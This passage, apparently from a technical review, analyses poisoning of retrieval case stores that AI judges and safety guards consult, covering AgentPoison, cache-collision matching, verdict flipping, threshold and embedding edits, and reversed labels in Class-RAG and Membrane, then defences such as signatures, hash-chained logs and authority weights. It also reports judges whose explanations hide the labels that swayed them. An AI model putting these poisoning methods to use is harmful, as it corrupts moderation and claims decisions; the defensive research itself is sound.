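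Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On hospital records, the search nearly always returned only planted records, but the agent followed them 92% to 98% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 8% to 22% of the time with Llama 3.

The harm figure also seems to include failures that the planted records didn't cause. One version of the question-answering agent got about half its questions wrong without any attack. Against that version, a rival attack filled the search results in only 1.2% of tests but still scored 45.1% on this measure, compared with 72.5% for AgentPoison.

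Later tests of AgentPoison gave different numbers. Gowda (2026) points out in *MEMSAD*, which mainly proposes a detector, that earlier reproductions had left the phrase out of their requests. Without it, the search returned a planted record for 25% of the targeted requests, compared with 100% when the phrase was present. *MemPoison*, the study of memory systems that rewrite what they store, also ran AgentPoison on a store that kept text word for word.

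| Test of AgentPoison, with the phrase in the request | Planted records | Retrieval success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 to 20 in stores of 700 to 23,000 | 81% (all results planted) | 59% of retrievals |
| *MemPoison*, text kept word for word | 1, with 2,000 harmless records | 43–83% (planted record ranked first) | 43–72% of requests |
| *MemPoison*, text rewritten | 1, with 2,000 harmless records | 0–54% (planted record ranked first) | 0–31% of requests |
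| Gowda, text kept word for word | 5, with 1,000 harmless records | 100% (planted record in top five) | 20% of retrievals, or 48% when the agent could use tools |

The studies define success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Gowda also found that retrieval fell to zero when the memory system Mem0 rewrote the records. Whether a store keeps the original wording therefore seems to matter more than the exact number of planted records.

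The phrase does help keep the attack from affecting other users. In the word-for-word store, the personal assistant answered 93% of ordinary requests correctly with no attack and 92% with AgentPoison's record present. It answered only 46% correctly under MINJA, whose records have no such phrase and were also retrieved for ordinary requests.

None of these tests involved an AI judge, and the own-and-donor experiment suggests that a phrase would be less useful against one. The phrase gets the planted case retrieved but doesn't make its facts resemble the submission's. For a judge that reads it, the planted case would be more like a near-copy of another request, whose verdict has much less influence. The phrase could do more harm in a system that only counts votes, unless that system rewrites submissions before embedding them, as CaseLaw does.

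### Matching someone else's submission

To get a rival's post blocked, an attacker would have to write a planted case that matches the post. The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that this kind of matching is possible in a cache. Their attacker asks a question worded so that its embedding is close to that of an ordinary question another user will ask. The system saves its own answer to the attacker's question, then returns that answer to the other user.

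In tests with 50 ordinary questions, this happened 86.9% of the time in the open-source cache GPTCache, 80.6% on Amazon's Bedrock service and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure. It never happened without an attack. When the attacker tuned the text on a different embedding model from the target's, the rate in GPTCache ranged from 50% to 87%.

A cache returns the saved answer without checking that it fits the new question, so the attack succeeds once the planted entry matches. But an AI judge that reads the cases it retrieves might notice that the planted one is about something else. The attacker also has to know or guess the text of the later submission in advance, which is easier for a common question than for a detailed insurance claim.

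### A fair appeal and a crafted match

A submission can resemble a past case for innocent reasons. Operators keep case stores to treat like cases alike, and a claimant who learns that a similar claim succeeded has good reason to describe their own in the same terms. Claims agencies and web forms also produce many nearly identical texts.

An appeal to precedent is fair when someone actually decided the earlier case, the decision was sound, and the two cases share the facts that matter under the rules. Text similarity doesn't establish any of these conditions. In the Steam example, changing the playtime from three hours to an hour and a half alters only a few words, but it turns a discretionary request into a guaranteed refund. Even a genuine approval of the hour-and-a-half claim is therefore weak support for the three-hour claim. A better precedent might involve another game and be worded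 quite differently.

Requiring a closer match wouldn't solve the problem, because it would exclude honest precedents with different wording before it excluded a planted near-copy, which has the highest similarity. Zhang and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing embeddings with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from data. A secure hash changes completely when one character changes, so an attacker can't work towards a chosen code in small steps. Small changes in wording must change an embedding only slightly, or the search couldn't find similar cases, so an attacker can approach a target gradually.

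An open appeal to an earlier case is easier to check than a crafted match. A claimant who names the case and explains why it applies gives a reviewer specific points to check, such as who decided the case and whether the shared facts matter. With a crafted match, the search retrieves the case and nobody has to argue that it is relevant. A reviewer needs the stored case's history and the rules it was meant to apply to detect the match, and a similarity score doesn't include that information.

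## Altering cases already in the store

An attacker can avoid having to get a new case retrieved by altering one that the search already returns for the intended submission. The altered case also keeps its original date and author, so it looks like part of the store's ordinary history. This takes more access than adding a case, which outsiders can sometimes manage. Changing or deleting a case usually requires an insider or a stolen password.

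*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between attackers who flip labels, add examples, remove them or replace them. It defines the robustness of a prediction as the fewest changes that would make it wrong. That definition suits a judge that counts votes, but a stored case has more parts than an example and its label.

| Edit | Judge that counts votes (CaseLaw) | Judge that reads the cases (Class-RAG) |
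|---|---|---|
| Recorded verdict | Moves a vote from one verdict to another | Changes the label the model reads |
| Rationale | Misleads auditors but leaves the vote alone | Gives the model a false reason |
| Facts | No effect until the system recomputes the embedding | Changes what the model compares with the submission |
| Embedding | Brings the case into a search or drops it from one | Same |
| Similarity threshold | Gives the case a vote or takes it away | No such field |
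| Mapping from policy to verdict | Changes the votes of every case under it | No such field |
| Deletion | Removes a vote and lets the next most similar case in | Lets in the next most similar case with the same label |

### Counting the votes

Suppose CaseLaw's search returns its usual 16 cases for a post. Six vote "high-risk", three vote "safe", and seven don't vote because they fall short of their similarity thresholds. "High-risk" wins by d = 3 votes, and the attacker wants "safe" to win outright.

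Flipping a stored case's verdict from "high-risk" to "safe" moves one vote to the other side, so the lead shrinks by two. To overturn a lead of d votes, the attacker needs ⌊d/2⌋ + 1 flips, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two flips turn a six-to-three vote for "high-risk" into a five-to-four vote for "safe".

Inserting a "safe" case adds one vote and pushes the least similar of the 16 cases out of the results. The lead shrinks by one if that case had no vote, and by two if its vote was "high-risk". The attacker therefore needs two to four insertions, assuming no existing "safe" vote drops out. Four is more likely in this example, because the cases that miss their thresholds tend to be the least similar ones. In the worst case, all three existing "safe" votes drop out, and the attacker needs seven insertions to outvote the six "high-risk" votes.

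When the judge retrieves the 16 most similar cases, deleting a "high-risk" one lets the 17th into the results. If the replacements don't vote, the attacker needs four deletions. If each replacement votes "safe", two are enough. But a replacement that votes "high-risk" cancels the deletion, and this could happen repeatedly where the store has many similar cases.

| Change | Number needed | With 6 votes against 3 |
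|---|---|---|
| Flip a verdict | ⌊d/2⌋ + 1 | 2 |
| Insert a case, if no vote for the attacker's side drops out | ⌊d/2⌋ + 1 to d + 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Delete a case, if the replacements don't vote | d + 1 | 4 |

No mix of these changes can alter the outcome with fewer records than flips alone would need. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved this for a plain vote among the nearest examples. Each changed, added or removed example takes at most one vote from the winner and gives at most one to the runner-up. The same reasoning holds with CaseLaw's thresholds, since one record still can't shift the lead by more than two.

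A vote among 16 cases can't offer much protection of this kind, because flipping nine votes overturns even a unanimous result. Jia and colleagues could guarantee some image recognition predictions against 1,000 poisoned examples, but by their formula such a guarantee requires a lead of about 2,000 votes.

The attacker also has to find the right records, which is easy for an insider who can run the search. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the verdicts in a store, and decisions shifted about twice as much when they chose the cases the search ranked highest as when they chose cases at random.

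### Ties and referrals

CaseLaw breaks ties by average similarity, which can let the attacker succeed with one fewer change. In the example, three insertions that displace only non-voting cases produce a tie at six votes each, and planted near-copies would probably win it because they are so similar to the post.

An attacker's choice of which case to flip can decide the verdict. Suppose the attacker is losing six to four. The six opposing cases have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.83, and the attacker's four average 0.85. Flipping the case at 0.95 produces a five-five tie, which the attacker wins because their side's average similarity is now higher, at 0.870 to 0.862. Flipping the case at 0.83 also produces a tie, but the attacker loses it, 0.846 to 0.886. Lu and colleagues saw no ties between the leading verdicts in their evaluation, but it didn't include an attacker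 trying to create one.

An attacker could also force CaseLaw to send the post to a human. In the six-against-three example, the attacker would raise the thresholds of all nine voting cases so that none of them counts. The attacker would not control the human's decision but could delay a rival's post. Raising thresholds across a whole topic could also overload the review team.

### Edits that leave the verdict and facts alone

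Raising a case's threshold removes its vote more reliably than deleting the case does. The case still takes up one of the 16 places, so no other case replaces it, and raising the thresholds of four of the six cases on the winning side always turns a vote of six against three into two against three. The altered records still contain accurate facts, correct verdicts and sensible rationales. CaseLaw's audits of new cases wouldn't reveal a false threshold, because they compare the recorded verdicts with a reviewer's own.

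A false embedding is just as hard to see. In the two-number example from the start, the submission was (3, 4) and case B, which had the verdict "remove", was (4, 3), so their similarity was 0.96. If someone overwrites B's embedding with (4, −3), the similarity drops to zero and B disappears from this search, although its text is unchanged. The reverse edit can bring an unrelated case with a genuine "keep" verdict to the top, and CaseLaw would count that case in full.

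Altering the mapping from policy to verdict can do more damage than altering any single record. CaseLaw lets operators revise this mapping when the rules change. If one line determines how the system treats insults that appear only in quotation, for example, changing that line changes the vote of every case it covers. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues doesn't help, because it depends on the number of altered records and this attack can succeed without altering any.

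The closest measurement of a wrong mapping's effect comes from a store that missed a genuine policy change. Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with a model that read cases from the same store but kept their old verdicts after new exemptions had changed the correct label of a fifth of the posts. The precision of the model with old verdicts, averaged over the four risk levels, fell from 64.9% to 54.1%. A model with no cases also fell, from 49.8% to 45.9%, so the new policy was somewhat harder to apply even without outdated verdicts. Subtracting that drop leaves about seven points that may be due to the outdated verdicts. An attacker who quietly restored an old mapping would leave the store in a similar state.

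Deletion leaves no false record to find, but deleting cases at random is an inefficient attack. On a set of unfamiliar prompts, some of them disguised with typos and similar tricks, Class-RAG's average score was 0.235 with no cases of that kind in its store, 0.501 with 212 and 0.677 with 1,691. However, Chen and colleagues chose the 212 to represent the full set. An attacker would delete the cases closest to the submission they wanted approved, and for a new kind of harm there might be only a handful of those.

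Deleting many cases with the same verdict would also unbalance the store. When the most common verdict in CaseLaw's store had eight times as many cases as the rarest, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any verdict fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Lu and colleagues kept the store the same size in this test. An attacker using only deletion would have to remove 8,750 of the 10,000 cases for one verdict to create that ratio, and a simple count would reveal the loss.

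### Reversing every verdict in Class-RAG

Yao and colleagues reversed at most half of the verdicts in their store. Chen and colleagues swapped every "safe" and "unsafe" label in Class-RAG's main store and removed the explanations. They then reran the unchanged classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8b, on test prompts from the same dataset as the store.

| Correct label | Prompts | "Safe" before | "Safe" after | Changed to the wrong answer |
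|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,181 | 39 | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 0 | 1,115 | 12.29% |

With the reversed store, the judge called 93% of all the prompts unsafe, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 46%. An attacker trying to get harmless prompts blocked would have succeeded nearly every time, while one trying to get harmful prompts approved would have succeeded with about one in eight. Even that lower rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying different prompts.

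Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to avoid harmful output and, in their view, left it with a memory of unsafe content. This is plausible, since a model that recognises a dangerous prompt might disregard a "safe" label on similar ones. But they did not test the explanation, for example by repeating the experiment with a model that had no safety training. The classifier may instead default to "unsafe" when its examples contradict what it learned, and the results don't show which explanation is correct.

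Later studies of reversed labels had mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the reversed label for only about half of the items in two sentiment datasets, but every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned reversed labels on tasks about understanding a given context. How far a model follows false verdicts therefore depends on the model and the task, but these results don't explain why one direction is so much easier than the other.

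Chen and colleagues ran the test to see whether the judge would adapt when an operator updates the store, not to evaluate security, so they saw the 99.49% as a success and the 12.29% as a shortcoming. They plan to make the model follow safe examples more closely. That would help operators correct overblocking, but it would also help attackers get harmful prompts approved.

The model dates from 2024, and the result may not hold for newer judges. The experiment also removed the explanations when it reversed the verdicts. Removing them is unlikely to have caused such a large effect by itself, but replacing them with false explanations that supported the reversed verdicts might have led the judge to pass more unsafe prompts.

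A pure vote offers none of this resistance. In CaseLaw, changing "high-risk" to "safe" shifts the count as much as the opposite change, whatever the post contains.

### Changing the facts and keeping the verdict

An attacker can also make a record's verdict contradict its facts by editing the facts. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests when shown three honest approvals, but 73.6% when the facts in the three approvals called for denial. Someone who wants a weak claim approved could therefore find past approvals and make their facts worse without changing any verdicts. A log that tracks only changed verdicts would not record these edits. The figures compare sets of near-copies prepared by the researchers, so they indicate what such edits could do when all three retrieved cases are false.

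Smaller edits can also do harm. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker kept every label but slightly changed the examples, such as by swapping words for synonyms or replacing single characters. GPT-4's accuracy on classification tasks fell by about 10%. The attack lowers overall accuracy without targeting a particular verdict, and the examples were selected at random. If a case store recomputes the embedding of an edited case, small changes to the text could also affect which submissions retrieve it.

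### Small changes to legal text

Rationales often state the rule behind a decision, when it took effect, whom it covers and which other rules it overrides. Changing any of these details could mislead an AI judge that reads the rationale. The best evidence comes from question answering about European Union law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used a model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions, each about how one legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity.

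Seven models answered the questions under three conditions: from memory, with the true legal texts, and with altered versions of those texts. Another model altered the texts by changing dates, scope or the relations between provisions, or by adding distracting material, but it never stated the wrong answer outright. The instructions included a warning that details in the texts might be incomplete or misleading.

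| Model | No text | True text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Six of the seven models scored lower, which means the altered texts led them to particular wrong answers. Prior knowledge gave little protection. Gemini answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, but with the altered texts it got wrong at least 56% of the questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

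Altering only some of the passages caused much of the loss in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell to 35.7% when Molfetta and colleagues altered a fifth of the passages, and to 14.8% when they altered all of them.

One question concerns the rules that governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced only the rules for saithe. The altered version implies that the regulation covered all fishing, and it moves the provisions on herring. Many of the edits, like this one, changed much more than a date. The altered texts kept most of the original vocabulary, but their word sequences had an average similarity of only 0.68 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

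Molfetta and colleagues argue that the models defer too much to authority and that larger models are worse. The evidence for the second claim is weak, since the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one on altered texts and the two GPT-OSS models were almost level. Llama resisted the altered texts best, but it also gained the least from the true ones, so it may simply have relied less on the texts.

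Deference is also only part of the explanation. If a text has been rewritten to support a different answer, a model that gives that answer has read the text correctly and needs another source to discover the change. An AI judge's prompt often includes the current policy, so the judge could check a rationale's claims about dates and exceptions against it. The judge has no such check on the facts of an old case, because the record the attacker edited may be the only account of them.

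## Provenance and access controls

If someone rewrites the facts of an old case, the operator can discover it only by comparing the record with something the attacker couldn't edit. Provenance makes that comparison possible by recording who created a stored case, when and by what process, and how it was later changed. Access controls limit who can change the store in the first place. Both can work even if the text of a poisoned case looks ordinary apart from its verdict.

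*SMSR* (2026), a paper on agent memory, proves that any fixed filter that examines only the text will admit some harmful record if the attacker has unlimited resources. The proof assumes that the attacker can always write fluent text with an embedding close to the target query's. In a case store, the attacker can do this simply by copying the submission. This is a worst-case result, so a filter might still catch most poisoned cases in practice.

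### Who may add or change a case

The simplest control separates the right to propose a case from the right to approve it. A customer, a moderator or a partner insurer can submit a case with a suggested verdict, but the search excludes it until an approver accepts it. This restricts writes through customer labels, appeals and imported datasets, since people with ordinary accounts can no longer change the live store themselves. The same split should cover edits to rationales, similarity thresholds and the mapping from policy to verdict, though it can't stop a dishonest approver.

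Two-person review, which requires approval from two people, is meant to stop that insider. If each reviewer missed one false case in five and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 25. But forged evidence that fools one reviewer will probably fool the other, and someone who sees a colleague's approval may check less carefully. Two insiders who work together can still approve any case.

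There is a little evidence that reviewers can recognise the right verdict from the facts. Yao and colleagues showed three people 20 of the near-copies from their refund experiments, without the recorded verdicts. Their agreed answers matched the case author's verdict every time. The sample was small, and it contained no forged facts, so the result is better evidence that reviewers can catch careless or false verdicts than that they can catch false evidence.

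Review is much harder when thousands of verdicts change at once, as they can in CaseLaw after a policy change. Reviewers could approve the new rule and then check a random sample of the changed records. If 100 of 10,000 changed records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But an attacker may need only two flipped verdicts to overturn a vote, and a sample of 300 from the same batch would include at least one of those two only about 6% of the time.

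### Limits on automatic write-back

An operator can stop the judge from automatically saving its verdicts to the case store by denying it write permission. Alternatively, the operator can require a person to approve each verdict before it enters the store, or have a model decide what to save.

Torres and colleagues tested three policies for saving memories in personal-assistant agents. Under the loosest, a model judges whether a memory will be useful. The middle one has a model score the memory's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, then applies two formulas. The strictest uses a seven-item checklist, and a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first model.

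With no policy, about 98% of the poisoned memories were admitted across the four models tested. The strictest policy reduced this to about 15% with three of the models, but only to 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. It disrupted ordinary work only slightly, but the attackers didn't know about the defence or try to get around it.

The middle policy shows why a rule designed for agents may not suit a case store. It calculates a vulnerability score V from the memory's type t and origin o, and rejects the memory if V reaches 0.6:

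V = t × (1 − o)

An instruction has t = 1 and an untrusted email has o = 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has V = 0.8 and the policy rejects it. A plain fact has t = 0, so V is zero whatever its source. A poisoned case reads as a plain fact, namely that a customer made a certain request and the operator approved it. The other formula, which combines usefulness and trust, could still reject the case, but a memory with the top usefulness score passes even with the lowest trust score.

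### Signatures, logs and snapshots

An approver signs a case by using a secret key to compute a code from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the contents. If someone with a stolen database password but no approver's key later edits the case, the check fails and the system can refuse to load it. The signature has to cover every field that can affect a verdict, including the threshold and the embedding, because an attacker can edit any field it leaves out and still pass the check.

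*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) reports that the major vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings, have no built-in way to check that embeddings are intact or to prove cryptographically where they came from. Operators may have to build these controls themselves.

A valid signature shows which key approved a case and that the case hasn't changed since, but not that the verdict was right. Signing the false records in the refund experiments would not have changed the text that DeepSeek read.

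Signatures on individual cases don't reveal that someone has deleted a case, because there is nothing left to check. They also don't reveal that someone has restored an old version, such as a mapping from policy to verdict that was correct last year. A signed manifest that lists a hash of the current version of every record can reveal both.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a manifest in question answering about building rules. Excluding every document not on the manifest was the most effective layer of the defence and blocked every poisoned passage. But the system, LightRAG, also turns documents into descriptions of entities and the relations between them. The manifest didn't cover those descriptions, and every remaining successful attack came through them. A case store has a similar gap if its manifest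 lists past disputes but omits the guidelines that a model wrote from them, as in CyberJurors.

The manifest also provided no way to distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment to the rules. Leaving out one unregistered amendment did no apparent harm only because, in 14 of 16 measurable items, its wording still reached the model through descriptions the manifest didn't cover. If the manifest had covered those descriptions, it would have blocked the genuine amendment there too, until someone registered it.

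An append-only change log keeps a permanent entry for each change, with its author and time. A common design links the entries by their hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th change, H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its hash and all the later ones. A copy of the latest hash, kept where the store's administrators can't reach it, is enough to expose the alteration. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and their relations. A signed hash would link each entity's current state to the import, code change or administrator's action that produced it.

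A log deters insiders who expect someone to read it, and investigators can use it to find which changes to undo. A false case can still affect verdicts until someone removes it. If several moderators share one login, the log also can't show which of them made a change.

Versioned snapshots are dated copies of the whole store. They shorten an attack by letting the operator return to a clean copy, but they don't block any route for writing to the store. Restoring a snapshot also removes every legitimate case added since and brings back verdicts that a later policy change had corrected, so it is usually better to then reapply the logged changes, leaving out the attacker's. If the judge saves its own verdicts, the log should also record which cases the judge retrieved for each one. Otherwise the operator can't find the later verdicts that a poisoned case influenced.

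### Keeping unvetted cases apart

An operator can keep unvetted cases in a separate store that the live judge doesn't search. Imported datasets, customers' cases and the judge's own verdicts can stay there until someone reviews them. This keeps false cases from reaching the judge before review, but whoever moves cases into the vetted store can still move a false one, and the judge can't use an urgent, legitimate case while it waits.

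A less strict arrangement keeps every case in one store and gives each an authority weight, a number that raises or lowers its retrieval rank according to how much the operator trusts its source. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a weight on an AI judge. Their experiment is the closest to the missing test of a poisoned case store, although its records hold general criteria rather than individual past cases.

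### How Membrane builds its memory

Membrane is a guard that decides whether a prompt is safe to pass to another model. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. Each record in its memory, called a cell, describes an attack's strategy, the action it requests and the harm it aims to cause. The cell also gives conditions for blocking a prompt and for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. For example, a cell about weapons blocks requests for operational detail framed as fiction or research, but allows brainstorming about defensive safety protocols.

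The memory grows from pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless:

1. The guard decides both prompts, and the system records whether it let the harmful one through, blocked the harmless one or got both right.
2. A model called the Memory Planner chooses to create, update or delete a cell, or to do nothing.
3. A model called the Memory Writer writes the cell's content.
4. Ordinary code checks the format, rejects near-duplicates and enforces a limit of 200 cells.

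A cell that passes takes effect immediately, without human review. For each new prompt, the search fetches 15 candidate cells. A model called the Retrieval Critic discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before it answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the critic rejects every candidate, the guard still receives the two highest-ranked ones, so a rejected cell can influence the decision. Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for all these roles.

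### Poisoning the memory

Choi and colleagues built a clean memory from 80 harmful prompts and 80 harmless counterparts, then added false cells at rates of 10% and 20%. The false cells treated safe requests as unsafe in one set of runs, to cause false refusals, and unsafe requests as safe in the other, to get harmful prompts approved.

One attacker controlled the feedback that the guard learns from but couldn't see inside the system, so each false cell had to pass through the learning pipeline. Another knew the format of the cells and wrote them directly into the store.

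| Attacker's access | Poison rate | False refusal rate when attacker seeks refusals | Harmful prompts approved when attacker seeks approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Learning pipeline | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Learning pipeline | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct writing, authority weight 1.0 | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Direct writing, authority weight 1.0 | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
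| Direct writing, authority weight 0.1 | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, authority weight 0.1 | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The attacker with direct access tripled the false refusals. The other attacker's increase, from 10.8% to 15.4%, is less certain because the percentages fit a test of 240 prompts, which would mean 11 extra refusals. The two sets of runs also started from different false refusal rates, 10.8% and 5.0%, although both memories were clean.

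Choi and colleagues report that 9.2% of retrieved sets contained a false cell in the worst case. Because refusals rose by 21 points, the figure is more likely the share of retrieved places that false cells took. With five places per prompt, false cells could then reach far more than 9.2% of the prompts.

The guard approved almost no additional harmful prompts. Choi and colleagues credit its instructions, which present cells as background and not as orders. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same instructions didn't stop the false refusals. The guard may tend to refuse when its information conflicts, as Class-RAG's classifier seemed to do when its labels were reversed. The harmful prompts may also have been fairly easy to recognize. With a clean memory, the guard approved 2.1% of them, compared with an average of 9.1% in the main evaluation. The false cells might have had more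 influence on harder prompts.

### Why a weight of 0.1 worked

Membrane multiplies each cell's similarity to the prompt by its authority weight w and ranks cells by the result:

score = w × (1 + cos) / 2

When Choi and colleagues cut the weight of unvetted cells from 1.0 to 0.1, the search stopped returning any of the planted cells. Under the scoring formula, a planted cell that matches the prompt perfectly (cosine 1) scores only 0.1 at that weight, while a vetted cell at right angles to the prompt (cosine 0) scores 0.5. The planted cell can outrank only vetted cells with a cosine below −0.8, which point in nearly the opposite direction from the prompt, and real texts rarely differ that much.

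A weight of 0.1 effectively excludes unvetted cells, provided there are enough vetted cells to fill the results. A milder weight gives much less protection. At 0.8, a planted cell that matches the query perfectly would still outrank every vetted cell with a cosine below 0.6.

The off switch also works only if nobody can forge the vetting. An attacker who can write a cell into the database may also be able to write its weight, unless the system stores weights elsewhere or signs them. Choi and colleagues note that a directly injected cell gets the full weight of 1.0 unless something marks it as unvetted.

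Cells from the learning pipeline also keep the full weight, so the lower weight does nothing against an attacker who works through the pipeline. In this system, "vetted" means only that a cell passed automatic checks. Lowering the weight of pipeline cells as well would stop the guard from learning until someone reviewed them. Choi and colleagues also left out fully adaptive attackers, who know the guard's prompt and write cells to exploit its conditions for allowing a request. These attackers might have more success getting harmful requests approved.

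### What happens to honest unvetted cases

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured what is lost through this kind of exclusion in agent memory. The system tested, Karunanidhi's own Aegis, labels each memory as trusted or untrusted according to the channel it came through, then ranks memories by the sum of a trust score and a similarity score. In the attack, plainly worded false statements making up 1.2% of the memory reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A filter on incoming text rejected none of the 360 false statements.

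Aegis's original trust score had no detectable effect. It could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.175, and the false statements gained 0.32 by being worded like the question. Karunanidhi then raised the penalty on untrusted memories to 0.245. A perfect similarity score was worth only 0.45, so an untrusted memory now needed a similarity about 0.54 higher than a trusted memory's to rank above it.

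The higher penalty helped when trusted memories held the answers. In a test where most untrusted memories were harmless, it raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the true answers came through an untrusted channel, the search returned no relevant memories for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A moderation team faces the same problem when a new kind of harm appears, because the only relevant cases may be ones nobody has vetted yet.

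Trust labels can also become wrong without anyone breaking into the store. Karunanidhi discusses work by Louck on laundering, in which an agent summarises an outsider's text and the summary inherits the agent's trusted status. A case store would have the same problem if a judge summarised a claimant's false account and the system recorded the judge as the source. Each case's provenance record should therefore include where its facts came from as well as who decided it.

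### Source labels in the prompt

An operator could instead tell the judge where each case came from and let it decide how much to trust the case. But source labels sway judges in ways their explanations don't reveal. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better text in each pair, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

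GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 18 percentage points more often when labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points. On creative writing, labels that credited one text to a human and the other to a language model shifted choices by 7 to 45 points, depending on the judge. The judges mentioned these labels in at most 2% of their explanations.

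Dates had an even larger effect on some judges. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts by 71 points. In a case store, a false date could make a planted case look like it reflects the latest policy.

The experiment used older models, and its labels described the texts being judged, not retrieved cases. The labels were also meant to be irrelevant, whereas a precedent's source is a legitimate reason to trust it more or less. But in the tests by Brown and colleagues, a false note about an expert's review led judges to reverse many correct verdicts, even when they could check the evidence themselves.

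Other evidence favours showing the labels. The study of building rules cites J. Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a simple note about credibility was the most effective defence they tested. The two findings are compatible, because a judge that responds strongly to labels will judge better when they are true and worse when they are false. A retrieval rule is easier to control than a label in the prompt, because the operator can calculate exactly how a weight changes the ranking, while a label's effect varies between models. It is probably safer to use provenance to decide which cases the judge sees and to keep the details in the log for human reviewers.

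### What official guidance asks for

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers data used to train and operate AI systems. It recommends access controls, hashes to detect tampering and a signed, append-only record of changes. Whoever revises data should sign the revision, and the updated data should go in as a new entry with the change documented. The report also advises organisations to protect data from insiders as soon as the data arrives.

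The agencies' advice on signatures refers to datasets that change a model's parameters, such as those for training and fine-tuning, so an operator who reads it narrowly might leave a case store unsigned. The agencies also call for fresh testing whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. If operators applied that to case stores, it would cover the feedback that Membrane learns from. The agencies warn that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, can't establish whether the content is true.

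*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends setting detailed permissions inside the vector store, strictly separating groups of users, accepting data only from verified sources, auditing regularly, and keeping unalterable logs of what the system retrieves. These logs are especially useful for a case store because they show which verdicts a poisoned case could have affected. The entry lists insiders as a source of poisoning but doesn't mention a second approver or rollback.

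One example of poisoning is a CV with hidden instructions to recommend the applicant. Software that finds hidden text could catch that, but not a visible, ordinary-looking case with the wrong verdict. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks in August. Vector and embedding weaknesses are still on the list, in ninth place, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

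Operators have little research to help them choose between these measures. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting the integrity of the stored knowledge or tracing failures back to it.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Operators choose editable stores because they can be updated quickly, and every approval slows those updates. Fast updating can make a guard more effective, as Membrane's results show. Choi and colleagues left one kind of attack at a time out of the guard's memory, then sent the guard prompts of that kind. A memory that kept learning did clearly better than a frozen one in 11 of 12 tests.

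The largest gain came on harmful AI agent tasks that used persuasion. The frozen guard let 73.9% of them through, while the guard that kept learning let 34.5% through. The false refusal rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. An operator who waited for people to approve each cell would have been running the frozen guard in the meantime.

The delay need not be long, because the first few cases seem to matter most. A separate test scored Membrane by F1, which here combines the share of harmful prompts blocked with the share of harmless ones allowed. The score rose by 32.6 points as the number of harmful prompts Membrane learned from grew from 0 to 80. About 20 of those points came from the first seven harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Two people could probably check seven cases within about an hour, which is still far quicker than retraining a model, so most of the advantage would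 remain.

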